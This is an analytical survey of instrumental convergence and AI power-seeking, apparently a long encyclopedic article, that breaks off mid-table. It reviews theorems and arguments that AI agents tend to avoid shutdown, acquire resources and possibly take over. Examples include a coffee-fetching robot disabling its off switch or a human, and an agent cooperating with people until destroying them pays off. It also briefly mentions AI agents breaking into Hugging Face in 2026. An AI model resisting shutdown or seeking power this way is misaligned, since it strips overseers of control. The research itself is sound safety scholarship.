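# Instrumental convergence toward power, and whether the pursuit of power undermines itself over long horizons

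## The thesis and the question of time

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims have reason to seek many of the same means. An agent is anything that chooses its actions for their consequences, such as a person, a company or perhaps a computer program. Most of the writing on the idea comes from people who study artificial intelligence, because if the idea is right, a machine with a harmless purpose might still collect money, computers and influence at other people's expense. The means they argue about most is power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formalises power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals or, without reference to goals, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

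An agent may have reason to start seeking power, but that reason may not last. The agent may achieve its goal, its rivals may unite against it, or it may wear out the land, machines or people its power depends on. An agent's horizon is how far ahead it looks. The longer the horizon, the more these possibilities affect what the agent decides today, and it is not obvious whether a long horizon makes power more or less attractive.

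### Ends, means and tax returns

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone does for pleasure. A surgeon, a retired monk and a professional gambler may have no final goals in common, yet each of them files, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of whatever they care about. Filing is a convergent instrumental goal because it serves many different final goals. It is also temporary, since once the return is in, nobody has a reason to file again until next year.

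### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He argued that such systems would tend to model their own workings and improve themselves, make their goals explicit as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and guard that function against tampering. They would also tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

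Omohundro's running example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) predicts that unless its builders take great care, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal. It needs no malice to do this, because it needs electricity to play, and space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) later restates the argument and adds that a system will prefer to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and can keep others from using them.

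Bostrom took over the core of the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner tug of the sort that people feel and sometimes resist. Nobody has a drive to file taxes. He named five kinds of instrumental goal:

- self-preservation;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals;
- cognitive enhancement, which covers better reasoning and more information;
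- technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into what the agent values;
- resource acquisition.

Nick Bostrom argues in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

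That wording covers a wide range of goals and situations but not all of them, so the same agent, with the same goal, could do better in some situations without the thing in question. The words "likely" and "many" weaken the prediction further. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, offers a semi-formal version that shows how loose the claim is. It starts with every goal that a computer program of between 20 and 1,000 bits can express, and excludes those that would take too much computation. A strategy counts as convergent if, for at least 90 per cent of the remaining goals, the best plan anyone could find seems to involve it. The article acknowledges that the 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and the judgement in each case is intuitive.

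Arbital also warns that a strategy has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 air ticket to San Francisco is more useful than no ticket to someone who wants to go there, but it is a poor buy if another seller charges $400. Power-seeking likewise has to be compared with alternatives such as waiting, trading, and making do with what one has, and a strategy that is better than these in the first year could be worse by the fiftieth.

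Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the concept of power plays little explicit part in Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers, but shows how naturally it covers the items they list. An agent that survives has at least some power to pursue its goals, and it would have none if it died. Resources, information, better reasoning and better technology all add to what an agent can do. Goal-content integrity fits less easily, because an agent that keeps its goals can do no more than before, but it ensures that the agent's later power goes on serving the same end. Tarsney thinks one could argue that every plausible item on such lists is a form of power or contributes to it, though his argument does not depend on this claim. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, also group acquiring resources, proliferating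 and avoiding shutdown as power-seeking behaviours.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it, a distinction that matters most when nobody knows the agent's goals. Thorstad also asks how much power agents would seek. Most people seek some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world, so evidence that agents want some power is weak evidence that they want all of it. Similarly, a reason to want more power this year is not by itself a reason to want more for ever.

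### With rivals and without

Bostrom's strongest claims concern a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rival. He grants that much human accumulation is about status, mates and influence. A singleton has no one to impress and no arms race to keep up with, so one might expect it to accumulate less. He also says it might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it, finds the cost too high, or has a final goal or binding commitment that rules it out. It may also hold back if it doubts its own stability. For example, a world government that feared breaking up would not want its successors to inherit weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make.

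He nonetheless rejects the conclusion that a singleton would stop acquiring resources at some modest level. Extra resources can run its mind faster and for longer, or provide backups and defences. Even if it cares only about its home planet, it could use matter from elsewhere to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, and to strengthen the planet's defences. Expansion also becomes easier, because one self-reproducing space probe can make all the later ones. Expansion could therefore remain worthwhile even if its returns shrink steeply.

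Even an impatient agent may have reason to keep expanding. Economists and computer scientists describe patience with a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay; a value near 1 means a patient agent. If γ is below 1, resources that arrive in the remote future are worth almost nothing today, but Bostrom argues that the resources spent to obtain them are discounted too. Suppose a probe launched at step t uses resources worth C and brings in resources worth R after a further d steps. Today the agent values what it spends at γᵗC and the return at γᵗ⁺ᵈR. The launch is worthwhile whenever γᵈR is greater than C, which does not depend on t. Impatience therefore matters only through the delay d between spending and collecting. A very impatient agent may never begin, but an agent that had reason to launch the first probe has the same reason to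 launch the thousandth, as long as R, C and d stay the same, which they may not.

The case for unlimited acquisition is much less certain when an agent has rivals. An agent among competitors of similar strength may find that acquiring more is not worth the resources, and one that starts late may find that others already hold everything within reach. Bostrom says that if an agent merely suspects it has powerful rivals, strategic considerations arise that nobody yet fully understands and that may qualify his examples in important ways. This is a large concession, because his case is strongest for an agent that has already won and can expand using few resources, while an agent that is not yet a singleton must first overcome rivals who can anticipate its plans.

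### Gaining, holding and spending

Joseph Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, writes that an agent with problematic objectives will generally have incentives to "gain and maintain forms of power". This leaves out expending power, and the differences between gaining, maintaining and expending it are central to whether pursuing power undermines itself over a long life.

An agent gains power when the range of outcomes it can bring about grows. It holds power when it acts to keep that range from shrinking, as a person does by putting savings in a safe. It spends power when it uses some of it up on one particular outcome and can bring about less afterwards, as the person does by spending the savings on a house. An agent that values power only as a means gains and holds it in order to spend it. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips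 as possible. Steel in a warehouse doesn't count towards that goal until it is made into paperclips. According to Arbital, if the AI also valued resources for their own sake, it might hold on to them and make fewer paperclips.

Some goals, however, require an agent to hold on to power indefinitely. A machine whose goal is to keep a button pressed for as long as possible would spend nearly all its effort guarding the button, for example by building fortresses around it and storing energy for repairs.

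In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article in Scientific American, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known example of holding power as a means to a goal. A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, even though nobody built in a wish to live, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off. Disabling the switch gives the robot no new abilities, so this is a pure case of holding, in which the robot keeps the little power it has until it can use it to fetch the coffee.

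In 2019 Russell defended the point in a Facebook thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a toy decision problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, and added, "You can turn it off." He also thought someone would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

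Both men are right about part of the errand. The robot has a reason to keep itself running until the coffee arrives, and none afterwards if the instruction really was for one cup. But LeCun's point is only partly reassuring, because delivering the coffee doesn't undo what the robot did to the human on the way, and an instruction to keep the office supplied with coffee would renew the reason every morning. How long the robot has a reason to seek power therefore depends on how someone has worded the goal.

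### Three ways it could end

LeCun's robot is an example of lapse, in which the agent no longer has a reason to gain more power. Bostrom gives a biological example in a footnote. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, for which it has little further use. Evidence for lapse would be an agent that passes up more power when that power is still available and no harder or riskier to gain than before. In a formal model where the agent has no rivals and nothing wears out, one can test for lapse directly by working out the best plan and checking whether the agent ever stops acquiring power for good. Lapse is harder to identify in a real system, which may stop because it has run out of time or opportunities, or because someone has blocked it.

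Provoked resistance is a different case, in which the agent still wants power but seeking it leads others to act in ways that leave the agent with less. Tony Zador, LeCun's ally in the 2019 thread, raised this objection to Russell's robot. He argued that unless the machine is omnipotent, killing humans carries a considerable risk that they will retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed. Russell replied that pressing the button is the best plan in the problem as he had defined it. That is true, but only because nobody in that problem can strike back once the human is switched off. Zador also doubted that killing other creatures is an effective solution in the long run. That is the claim in dispute, and in the thread he offered little support for it beyond remarking that such killing is not a common solution in nature.

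To establish provoked resistance, one must show that the agent ends with less power than it would have had if it had sought less, and that this shortfall disappears when others cannot respond. Showing that others fight back is not enough, since an agent can lose a good deal to opposition and still come out ahead.

Depletion occurs when gaining power destroys what that power depends on, as when a farmer takes so much from the soil this year that there is no harvest next year. The loss occurs even if nobody else reacts. Arbital makes a related point when it remarks that a paperclip maximiser would not necessarily tear apart a working paperclip factory for its materials, at least until the factory had made all the clips it was going to make. An agent that spends power gets the outcome it used its power to get, whereas a depleting agent loses ability while trying to gain more. Other agents can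 be among the things it destroys. If a trading partner perishes and nobody is left to supply what it supplied, the loss is depletion rather than the resistance the agent would meet if the partner fought back.

A far-sighted agent complicates this because it may foresee the war or the dead soil and hold back. Then no loss occurs, and an onlooker sees only restraint, which looks much like lapse. To tell them apart, one has to ask what the agent would do if the danger went away. Bostrom closes his paper with this worry. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi might promote human welfare as long as that served the calculation, but it would change its behaviour as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity. Such an agent would have been waiting, even if it had no date in mind, and would not have given up the pursuit of power.

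An agent can also keep its power in a different form. In Bostrom's account, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. It loses the freedom to cheat but gains access to deals that nobody would otherwise offer it, and may well end up more powerful. Omohundro expects systems to copy themselves or build proxies that promote the same ends, so the loss of any one machine matters less than it seems to. Zador suggested in the 2019 thread that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field and harm no one; Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes people want to avoid. An agent fully gives up power only if it can bring about less afterwards, does not expect to regain what it lost, and leaves behind nothing that uses the power for the same ends.

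### Eight cases

Real struggles for power mix these mechanisms. A conqueror may tire, overreach and strip the land within the same ten years, and historians may never agree on which of these caused his downfall. Eight simpler cases separate the mechanisms by leaving out most of the detail of real struggles.

The simplest case is a reinforcement-learning agent choosing among states, with no rivals and nothing to wear out, so only its patience and the layout of its options can change what power is worth to it. An agent whose goals are unknown isolates the step from what is useful to what an observer can predict. An agent whose goal is met, changed or handed on isolates lapse. A sole owner that can use up or conserve its environment isolates depletion, because no other agent contributes to the result.

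Another case has several agents competing for the same resources, where one agent's restraint may only leave more for its rivals. Civilisations expanding over cosmic time have the longest horizon physics allows, and they show the effects of distance and delay. An AI's choice between taking over and trading with humans depends on how much other agents are worth to it alive and working. The remaining case is from 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That intrusion and a number of laboratory tests provide observed behaviour to compare with the theory.

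## A reinforcement-learning agent choosing among states

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by giving it numerical rewards. Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, a rule for which state follows each action (for certain or with fixed probabilities), and a reward for each state. The discount factor γ again measures the agent's patience. In the video game Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, a state is everything on the screen at one moment. The next screen depends only on the current screen and the player's next move.

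A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state. An optimal policy maximizes the expected discounted total reward, and the maximum starting from state s is called the optimal value of s, written V*(s). The agent has no rivals, since even Pac-Man's ghosts follow fixed rules and so count as part of the environment. Nothing wears out unless the environment's transition rules include wear.

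### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this model into a theory of power. In their theory a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, plays the part of a final goal. The optimal value of a state shows how well an agent with one particular goal can do from there. Averaging it over many reward functions shows how well agents in general can do from there, and this average is the basis of their definition. They subtract the reward of the state the agent is already in, since it has no control over that, and rescale the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

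POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

For a patient agent, a state's power is roughly the reward per step that the agent can secure from the next step onwards. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A state with no exit then has power 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, it gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. In general, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1). Partial access also adds power. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can rest in its own state but can visit the neighbouring one only every other step, and a very patient agent there has power of about 0.58.

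One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with more power on average. An agent can therefore seek power in this sense and still end up with less than it had before.

### A hub and four end states

In a small example of this, an agent at the start state has two actions. One leads to a permanent end state, and the other leads to a hub from which the agent can reach any of three other permanent end states. The reward of each end state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent knows all four rewards, and once it reaches an end state it collects that state's reward at every step. The start and the hub give no reward.

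A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up. At the start it can choose the best of four draws, so its power is 4/5. At the hub it can choose the best of three, so its power is 3/4, and in an end state its power is 1/2. Its power falls at both steps, even though it takes the more powerful branch.

The extra step matters to a less patient agent. Let r be the reward of the lone end state and m the highest reward among the three end states behind the hub. The direct route gives r at every step from the first onwards, for a discounted total of γr/(1 − γ). The route through the hub gives m at every step from the second onwards, for a total of γ²m/(1 − γ). The hub is better when γm > r. Since r is uniform, this happens with probability γm for any given m, and m averages 3/4, so the hub is better with probability 0.75γ. When γ is below 2/3, fewer than half of agents go there.

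The start state's power also depends on the discount factor γ. It is the average of the larger of r and γm, which equals 0.5 + 0.3γ².

| Discount factor γ | Share of agents that go to the hub | Power at the start | Power at the hub | Power in an end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 38% | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 71% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
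| Limit as γ nears 1 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

An agent with γ below about 0.91 gains power by moving to the hub, because the three end states behind it are now one step closer. A more patient agent loses power by the same move, because being a step closer to those three matters too little to make up for losing access to the fourth. At γ = 0.5 the move would raise an agent's power from 0.58 to 0.75, yet 62 per cent of agents decline it, since they would lose more reward from the delay than they would gain from the wider choice.

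### What "most reward functions" means

The percentages in the table depend on the rewards being independent and uniform. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that holds without this assumption, so they counted permutations. They call the set of reward functions produced by shuffling one function's rewards among the states in every possible way its orbit. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour it as favour the alternative.

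In the hub example, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states. The highest reward is at the lone end state in six of these assignments and at a state behind the hub in the other 18. A very patient agent therefore goes to the hub in three quarters of the assignments, whatever the four rewards are.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its main theorem for agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, which is the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Only the states such an agent keeps visiting forever affect that average. Suppose one set of these long-run destinations contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. If the two sets also don't overlap with each other or with the remaining destinations, then for most reward functions the larger set is at least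 as likely to contain the optimal destination. Such agents therefore tend not to settle in any given state when others are available. Shutdown is usually one state with no exit, so they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, if going left means immediate death and going right leaves thousands of possible futures, most reward functions favour going right, including many unrelated to the game's score.

The theorem covers only where agents end up. It rules out a robot settling in the centre of a room, but the robot may still cross the centre on its way elsewhere.

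Turner and colleagues also proved a result that holds at every discount factor, though its conditions are harder to meet. One action must lead to a copy of every option the other leads to, with the same timing. The hub example fails this condition because the agent can receive reward from the lone end state from the first step, but must pass through the hub before receiving any from the states behind it. If the agent could stay in the hub, and the hub could have a reward of its own, that branch would contain a copy of the direct one plus three further options. Going to the hub would then be optimal for most reward functions, however impatient the agent was. In their household example, a robot in a room with a vase would strictly reduce its options by breaking the vase immediately, so optimal policies tend to avoid doing so.

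Counting permutations gives every shuffle equal weight, but as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, people who design AI systems don't choose reward functions by shuffling numbers. Designers usually try to specify a good one, though it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them, but they leave open when seeking power disempowers others. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The theorems alone don't support that prediction, because taking over the world involves rivals and the model includes no other agents.

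### College and trade school

Agents don't always head for the most powerful state they can reach. Turner at first interpreted an early version of the theory to mean roughly that they do, until Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the paper, and Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out the mistake. The blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* corrects it using an example Shah suggested.

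A school leaver can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third. They can still go to college after trade school, but they can't go to trade school after college. Trade school therefore keeps all three careers open, while college keeps only two. If the careers have independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and no other state gives any reward, a patient person has power 3/4 at trade school and 2/3 at college.

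Yet for two thirds of people, the best career is one of the two that college leads to, and going to trade school first would delay it. They therefore go straight to college, the less powerful state, and give up an extra option at trade school that they would not have used.

The example rules out any theorem that agents always seek the states with the most power, because some of those states are too far out of the way. The permutation results still hold because they compare options on separate paths, whereas here one path rejoins the other. An agent's best move also depends on where it starts. Someone already at trade school has all three careers available and doesn't need to make a detour.

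This assumes that the agent knows its goal and the whole map. In the discussion under the post, Turner distinguishes a low discount factor from an inability to plan far ahead. An agent with a low γ may foresee a distant reward but care little about it, while an agent that can plan only k steps ahead may care a lot about later rewards but be unable to work out a route to them. Turner agrees that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for the second kind of agent. A commenter adds that a state with routes to almost everywhere probably keeps most of them if a few links turn out to be wrong, so power also protects against errors in the map. People often save money for both reasons, without knowing what they will want it for. The theorems leave these reasons out, so they may understate how strongly an uncertain agent would prefer to keep its options open.

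### Agents that are not optimal

Few real programs find the optimal policy except in small problems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that makes a choice based on some setting, such as a reward function or a number. A procedure is retargetable if shuffling the setting can change its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

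They illustrate the idea with a Pac-Man who can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Suppose he assigns utilities of 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, so he chooses death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes him choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes him choose the apple. Each assignment that leads to death can therefore be turned into two that lead to survival. More generally, suppose n different swaps each change the choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one, and no two of them ever produce the same assignment. Then, among all the assignments that use the same numbers, at least n times as many lead to the larger set as to the smaller.

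The theorem covers some procedures that are barely agents. One reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another picks among the three outcomes at random and so survives two times in three. A procedure that chooses death whatever its setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Even the random picker "tends to seek power" in this sense, because two of the three outcomes involve being alive and so it survives more often than not. It would not go around an obstacle to reach either of them. A sustained effort to gain power over many years requires something more, such as a planner that keeps choosing the same goal as circumstances change. Turner and Tadepalli argue that useful training methods will supply more of this. A method that can train a program for many different tasks is retargetable almost by definition, and they speculate that methods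 will become more retargetable as they improve. They use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of traps and treasure that was long difficult for AI programs, to work out what such methods would tend to produce.

### Agents that come out of training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind asked what follows if training has already narrowed down the agent's possible goals. They begin with the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set, and assume that the agent has learned a randomly chosen member of it.

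The game CoinRun shows why the set can contain unwelcome goals. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it can reach only states it never visited in training. Training did not constrain the rewards of those states, so swapping them gives another goal compatible with training. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a state the agent can revisit indefinitely makes the agent prefer to carry on. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent when n is nine.

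Whether a state qualifies depends on the discount factor, γ, because the agent's visits to the state, each discounted for delay, must add up to more than one. If the agent can stay in a state two steps away, they add up to γ/(1 − γ), so γ must exceed 1/2. If the state is ten steps away, γ must exceed roughly 0.82. More distant states therefore qualify when the agent is more patient, which strengthens the case for staying on.

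The threshold is one because shutdown gives a reward only once in this model, while Turner and colleagues let an end state give its reward at every step from then on. If the lone end state in the hub example gave its reward only once and the three behind the hub still gave theirs at every step, the share of agents going to the hub at γ = 0.9 would rise from 68 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. A patient agent therefore needs an exceptionally good reason to accept shutdown if it will collect nothing afterwards. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no state has a negative reward. Without that assumption the result can reverse, because an agent that loses a point for every step it runs has good reason to shut down quickly.

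They list these assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. One of the most doubtful is that the goal is picked at random, since training may favour some compatible goals heavily over others. Another doubtful assumption is that the agent has learned a goal at all. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards in training adjust a network's inner workings, which doesn't guarantee that the trained network will try to get reward, especially in situations unlike its training. Turner has since come to regard the focus on optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI alignment, though he thinks the retargetability results are more likely to apply to real systems. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* questions how relevant any of these theorems are to the danger from AI.

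### Power over a whole lifetime

Under this definition, no action can be expected to increase an agent's power in the limit of perfect patience. The agent can already reach, by making its next move, anything it could reach afterwards, so its present power is at least the average of what it will have after that move. If outcomes depend partly on chance, it may still gain power by luck.

This sounds odd, because some people do set out to become powerful and succeed. But by this measure, a penniless woman who is certain to be able to earn a fortune in thirty years is already as powerful as a rich one. Earning the money brings a distant option closer, which counts as a gain only under an impatient measure. For a perfectly patient agent, seeking power therefore means keeping options that another choice would destroy.

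Choices that the agent can easily undo barely affect its power. Turner and colleagues proved that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that can each reach the other in one step differ in power by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The large losses come from choices that permanently rule out some outcomes. If a very patient agent starts with 16 possible end states and passes four irreversible forks, each of which halves the number still available, its power falls from 0.94 to 0.89, 0.80, 0.67 and finally 0.50. It loses about 0.05 at the first fork and 0.17 at the last, so most of the decline comes late.

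This decline doesn't harm the agent, because power is an average over many goals and the agent has only one. In the hub example, a very patient agent that goes through the hub can expect 4/5 at the start, at the hub and in its chosen end state, because it was always heading for the best of the four end states. It loses only the ability to serve goals it doesn't have. If the hub allowed it to wait, it could keep power of 3/4 forever, but it would never collect any reward, so no agent with a positive reward on offer would choose to do this.

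Once the agent has reached its chosen end state, it has no reason to return to the hub, even if someone builds a free road there. This is the plainest case of lapse, but it depends on no new end states becoming reachable. Suppose the new road leads instead to a second hub with ten previously unreachable end states, whose rewards are drawn from the same distribution. The best of these ten beats the best of the original four with probability 10/14, so about 71 per cent of very patient agents would leave.

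## An agent whose goals are unknown

The agents in Turner and colleagues' model know their own rewards, but someone forecasting an unfamiliar agent's behavior may know nothing about its goals. The instrumental convergence thesis seems to make a forecast possible anyway. If power helps with almost any goal, the forecaster can expect the agent to seek power whatever its goal is.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. What an agent gives up to gain power also depends on its goal. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to gather resources.

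One reply is that power becomes easier to get as ability grows. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, imagine a mathematician who would cross the street for an extra $10 million but might not spend much of her life getting rich. For a sufficiently capable machine, gaining many kinds of power might be as easy as crossing the street. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about its desires. That is true of time and effort, but the chance of failure doesn't depend on what the agent wants, and greater ability usually reduces it.

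### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Someone forecasting Sia's behavior knows its options and beliefs, and knows that it chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Sia's desires are a function that assigns a number to each world, or complete way things could turn out.

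The forecaster knows nothing about these numbers and so treats them as random. Gallow sets three conditions on this randomness. The forecaster expects Sia to value every world equally on average, thinks the value Sia gives any world is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it, and learns nothing about how much Sia values one world from how much it values another.

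Gallow also counts the choice itself as part of the world. Earning a million dollars and stealing it therefore lead to different worlds, and Sia may care about the difference. Similarly, if Sia most wants to calculate digits of π, it may prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to conquer humanity.

Gallow proves from these conditions that, for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, however much money, technology or safety one of them brings. But with three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be Sia's first choice, and he finds three biases of this kind.

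### Chance, desires and later choices

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about the value of each world follows the same bell curve. The forecaster's uncertainty about an act's expected utility for Sia then has a spread proportional to √(Σp²), where the p are the probabilities of the worlds the act might lead to. An act with one certain result has a spread of 1 on this scale. An act with four equally likely results has a spread of 1/2, because high and low values tend to cancel out. If Sia can choose between one act with a certain result and two acts with four equally likely results each, it picks the certain act about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. The chance that Sia picks the certain act can never exceed 50 per cent, because that act beats any single rival only half the time.

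Gallow sees no reason to think this favours most of the means on Bostrom's list. Sia can't foresee what an improved version of its mind would choose, so cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance. A novel and disruptive agent may even leave more to chance by surviving than by dying.

Sia is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. The three possible worlds are a with the old desires, b with the old desires, and a with the new ones. If the forecaster is equally uncertain about all three, each is Sia's favourite with probability 1/3, so Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow therefore finds goal-content integrity the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

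The remaining bias is toward choices that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, a different prize is available each day, and Sia can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, the first has a one in ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia has a 90 per cent chance of waiting. The bias shrinks as fewer prizes remain. If Sia is still waiting on the ninth day, two prizes are left, and Sia is as likely to take that day's prize as to wait for the last.

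A bias toward more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Gallow imagines offering Sia repeated rounds of Russian roulette. In each round it can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with one chance in six of dying and a new choice if it survives. With a maximum of ten rounds, Sia has eleven plans, because it can take the safe option in any one of the ten rounds or never take it. Only the plan of taking the safe option in the first round avoids the gun. If all eleven were equally likely, Sia would play the first round with probability 91 per cent, and a Sia that played all ten would survive with probability 16 per cent. Plans with more rounds leave more to chance, which lowers the 91 per cent figure somewhat, but Gallow still expects a Sia that fixes its whole plan at the start to be much more likely to play than to take the safe option. A Sia that reconsiders before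 each round takes the safe option more often.

### Why Gallow thinks the biases are too weak

Bostrom argued that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Gallow thinks the three biases give that claim weak support at best. A bias here only means that Sia is more likely to choose an act than if the choice were random. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

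He also finds it unclear whether the biases favour harming people. Humans might threaten Sia's survival or try to change its desires, but they might also help it get what it wants. A world with other agents may present Sia with more choices, since other agents tend to force decisions. A plan to exterminate humanity would also depend on how people responded, which could leave much to chance.

One reader of the draft Gallow posted online argued that he had asked the wrong question, because his even-odds result compares whole plans. In the reader's example, Sia has a million steps to make small edits to the world, but it can spend the first step improving its technology so that each later edit has ten times the effect. Any particular plan that begins with the improvement has even odds of beating any plan that doesn't. Yet nearly all the best plans could begin with the improvement, which is what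 people usually mean by instrumental convergence.

Gallow replied that he didn't know what Sia would do in this example. An early action that opens up more later choices is part of more plans, but those plans may also be less predictable. The reader then removed both effects from the example by making every result certain and giving Sia the same number of actions with or without the improvement.

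Under Gallow's conditions, that change makes the odds even again, so the reader's example works only if one of those conditions is dropped. Other readers objected to the same condition, arguing that similar worlds should have similar values. Suppose small edits can reach five nearly identical worlds and large edits can reach five very different ones. If all ten values are independent, Sia's favourite is equally likely to be in either group. If nearly identical worlds have nearly the same value, the first five amount to roughly one draw, and Sia's favourite is in the second group about five times in six. Most goals that people discuss, from making paperclips to curing diseases, treat nearly identical worlds alike. For these goals, the readers' assumption is more realistic than Gallow's. It restores much of the case for technology and resources, because an agent that can make large changes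 is more likely to be able to make one it wants.

### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney starts from similar ignorance about the agent's goals but represents its situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, so it gives every final outcome a probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. He compares the agent's power at different points in the tree by comparing the lotteries it can obtain from each.

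The agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Tarsney assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals, that no set of goals is impossible from the start, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that likes one outcome may tend to like others too. Only final outcomes have utility, so a slow route to power is no worse than a fast one unless the outcomes include the delay.

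He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence, for an agent choosing between two branches. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the branch with more power, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if it chooses it with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his assumptions. Tarsney's result depends on what "more power" means:

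| What gives one branch more power than another | Strongest form of convergence Tarsney proves |
|---|---|
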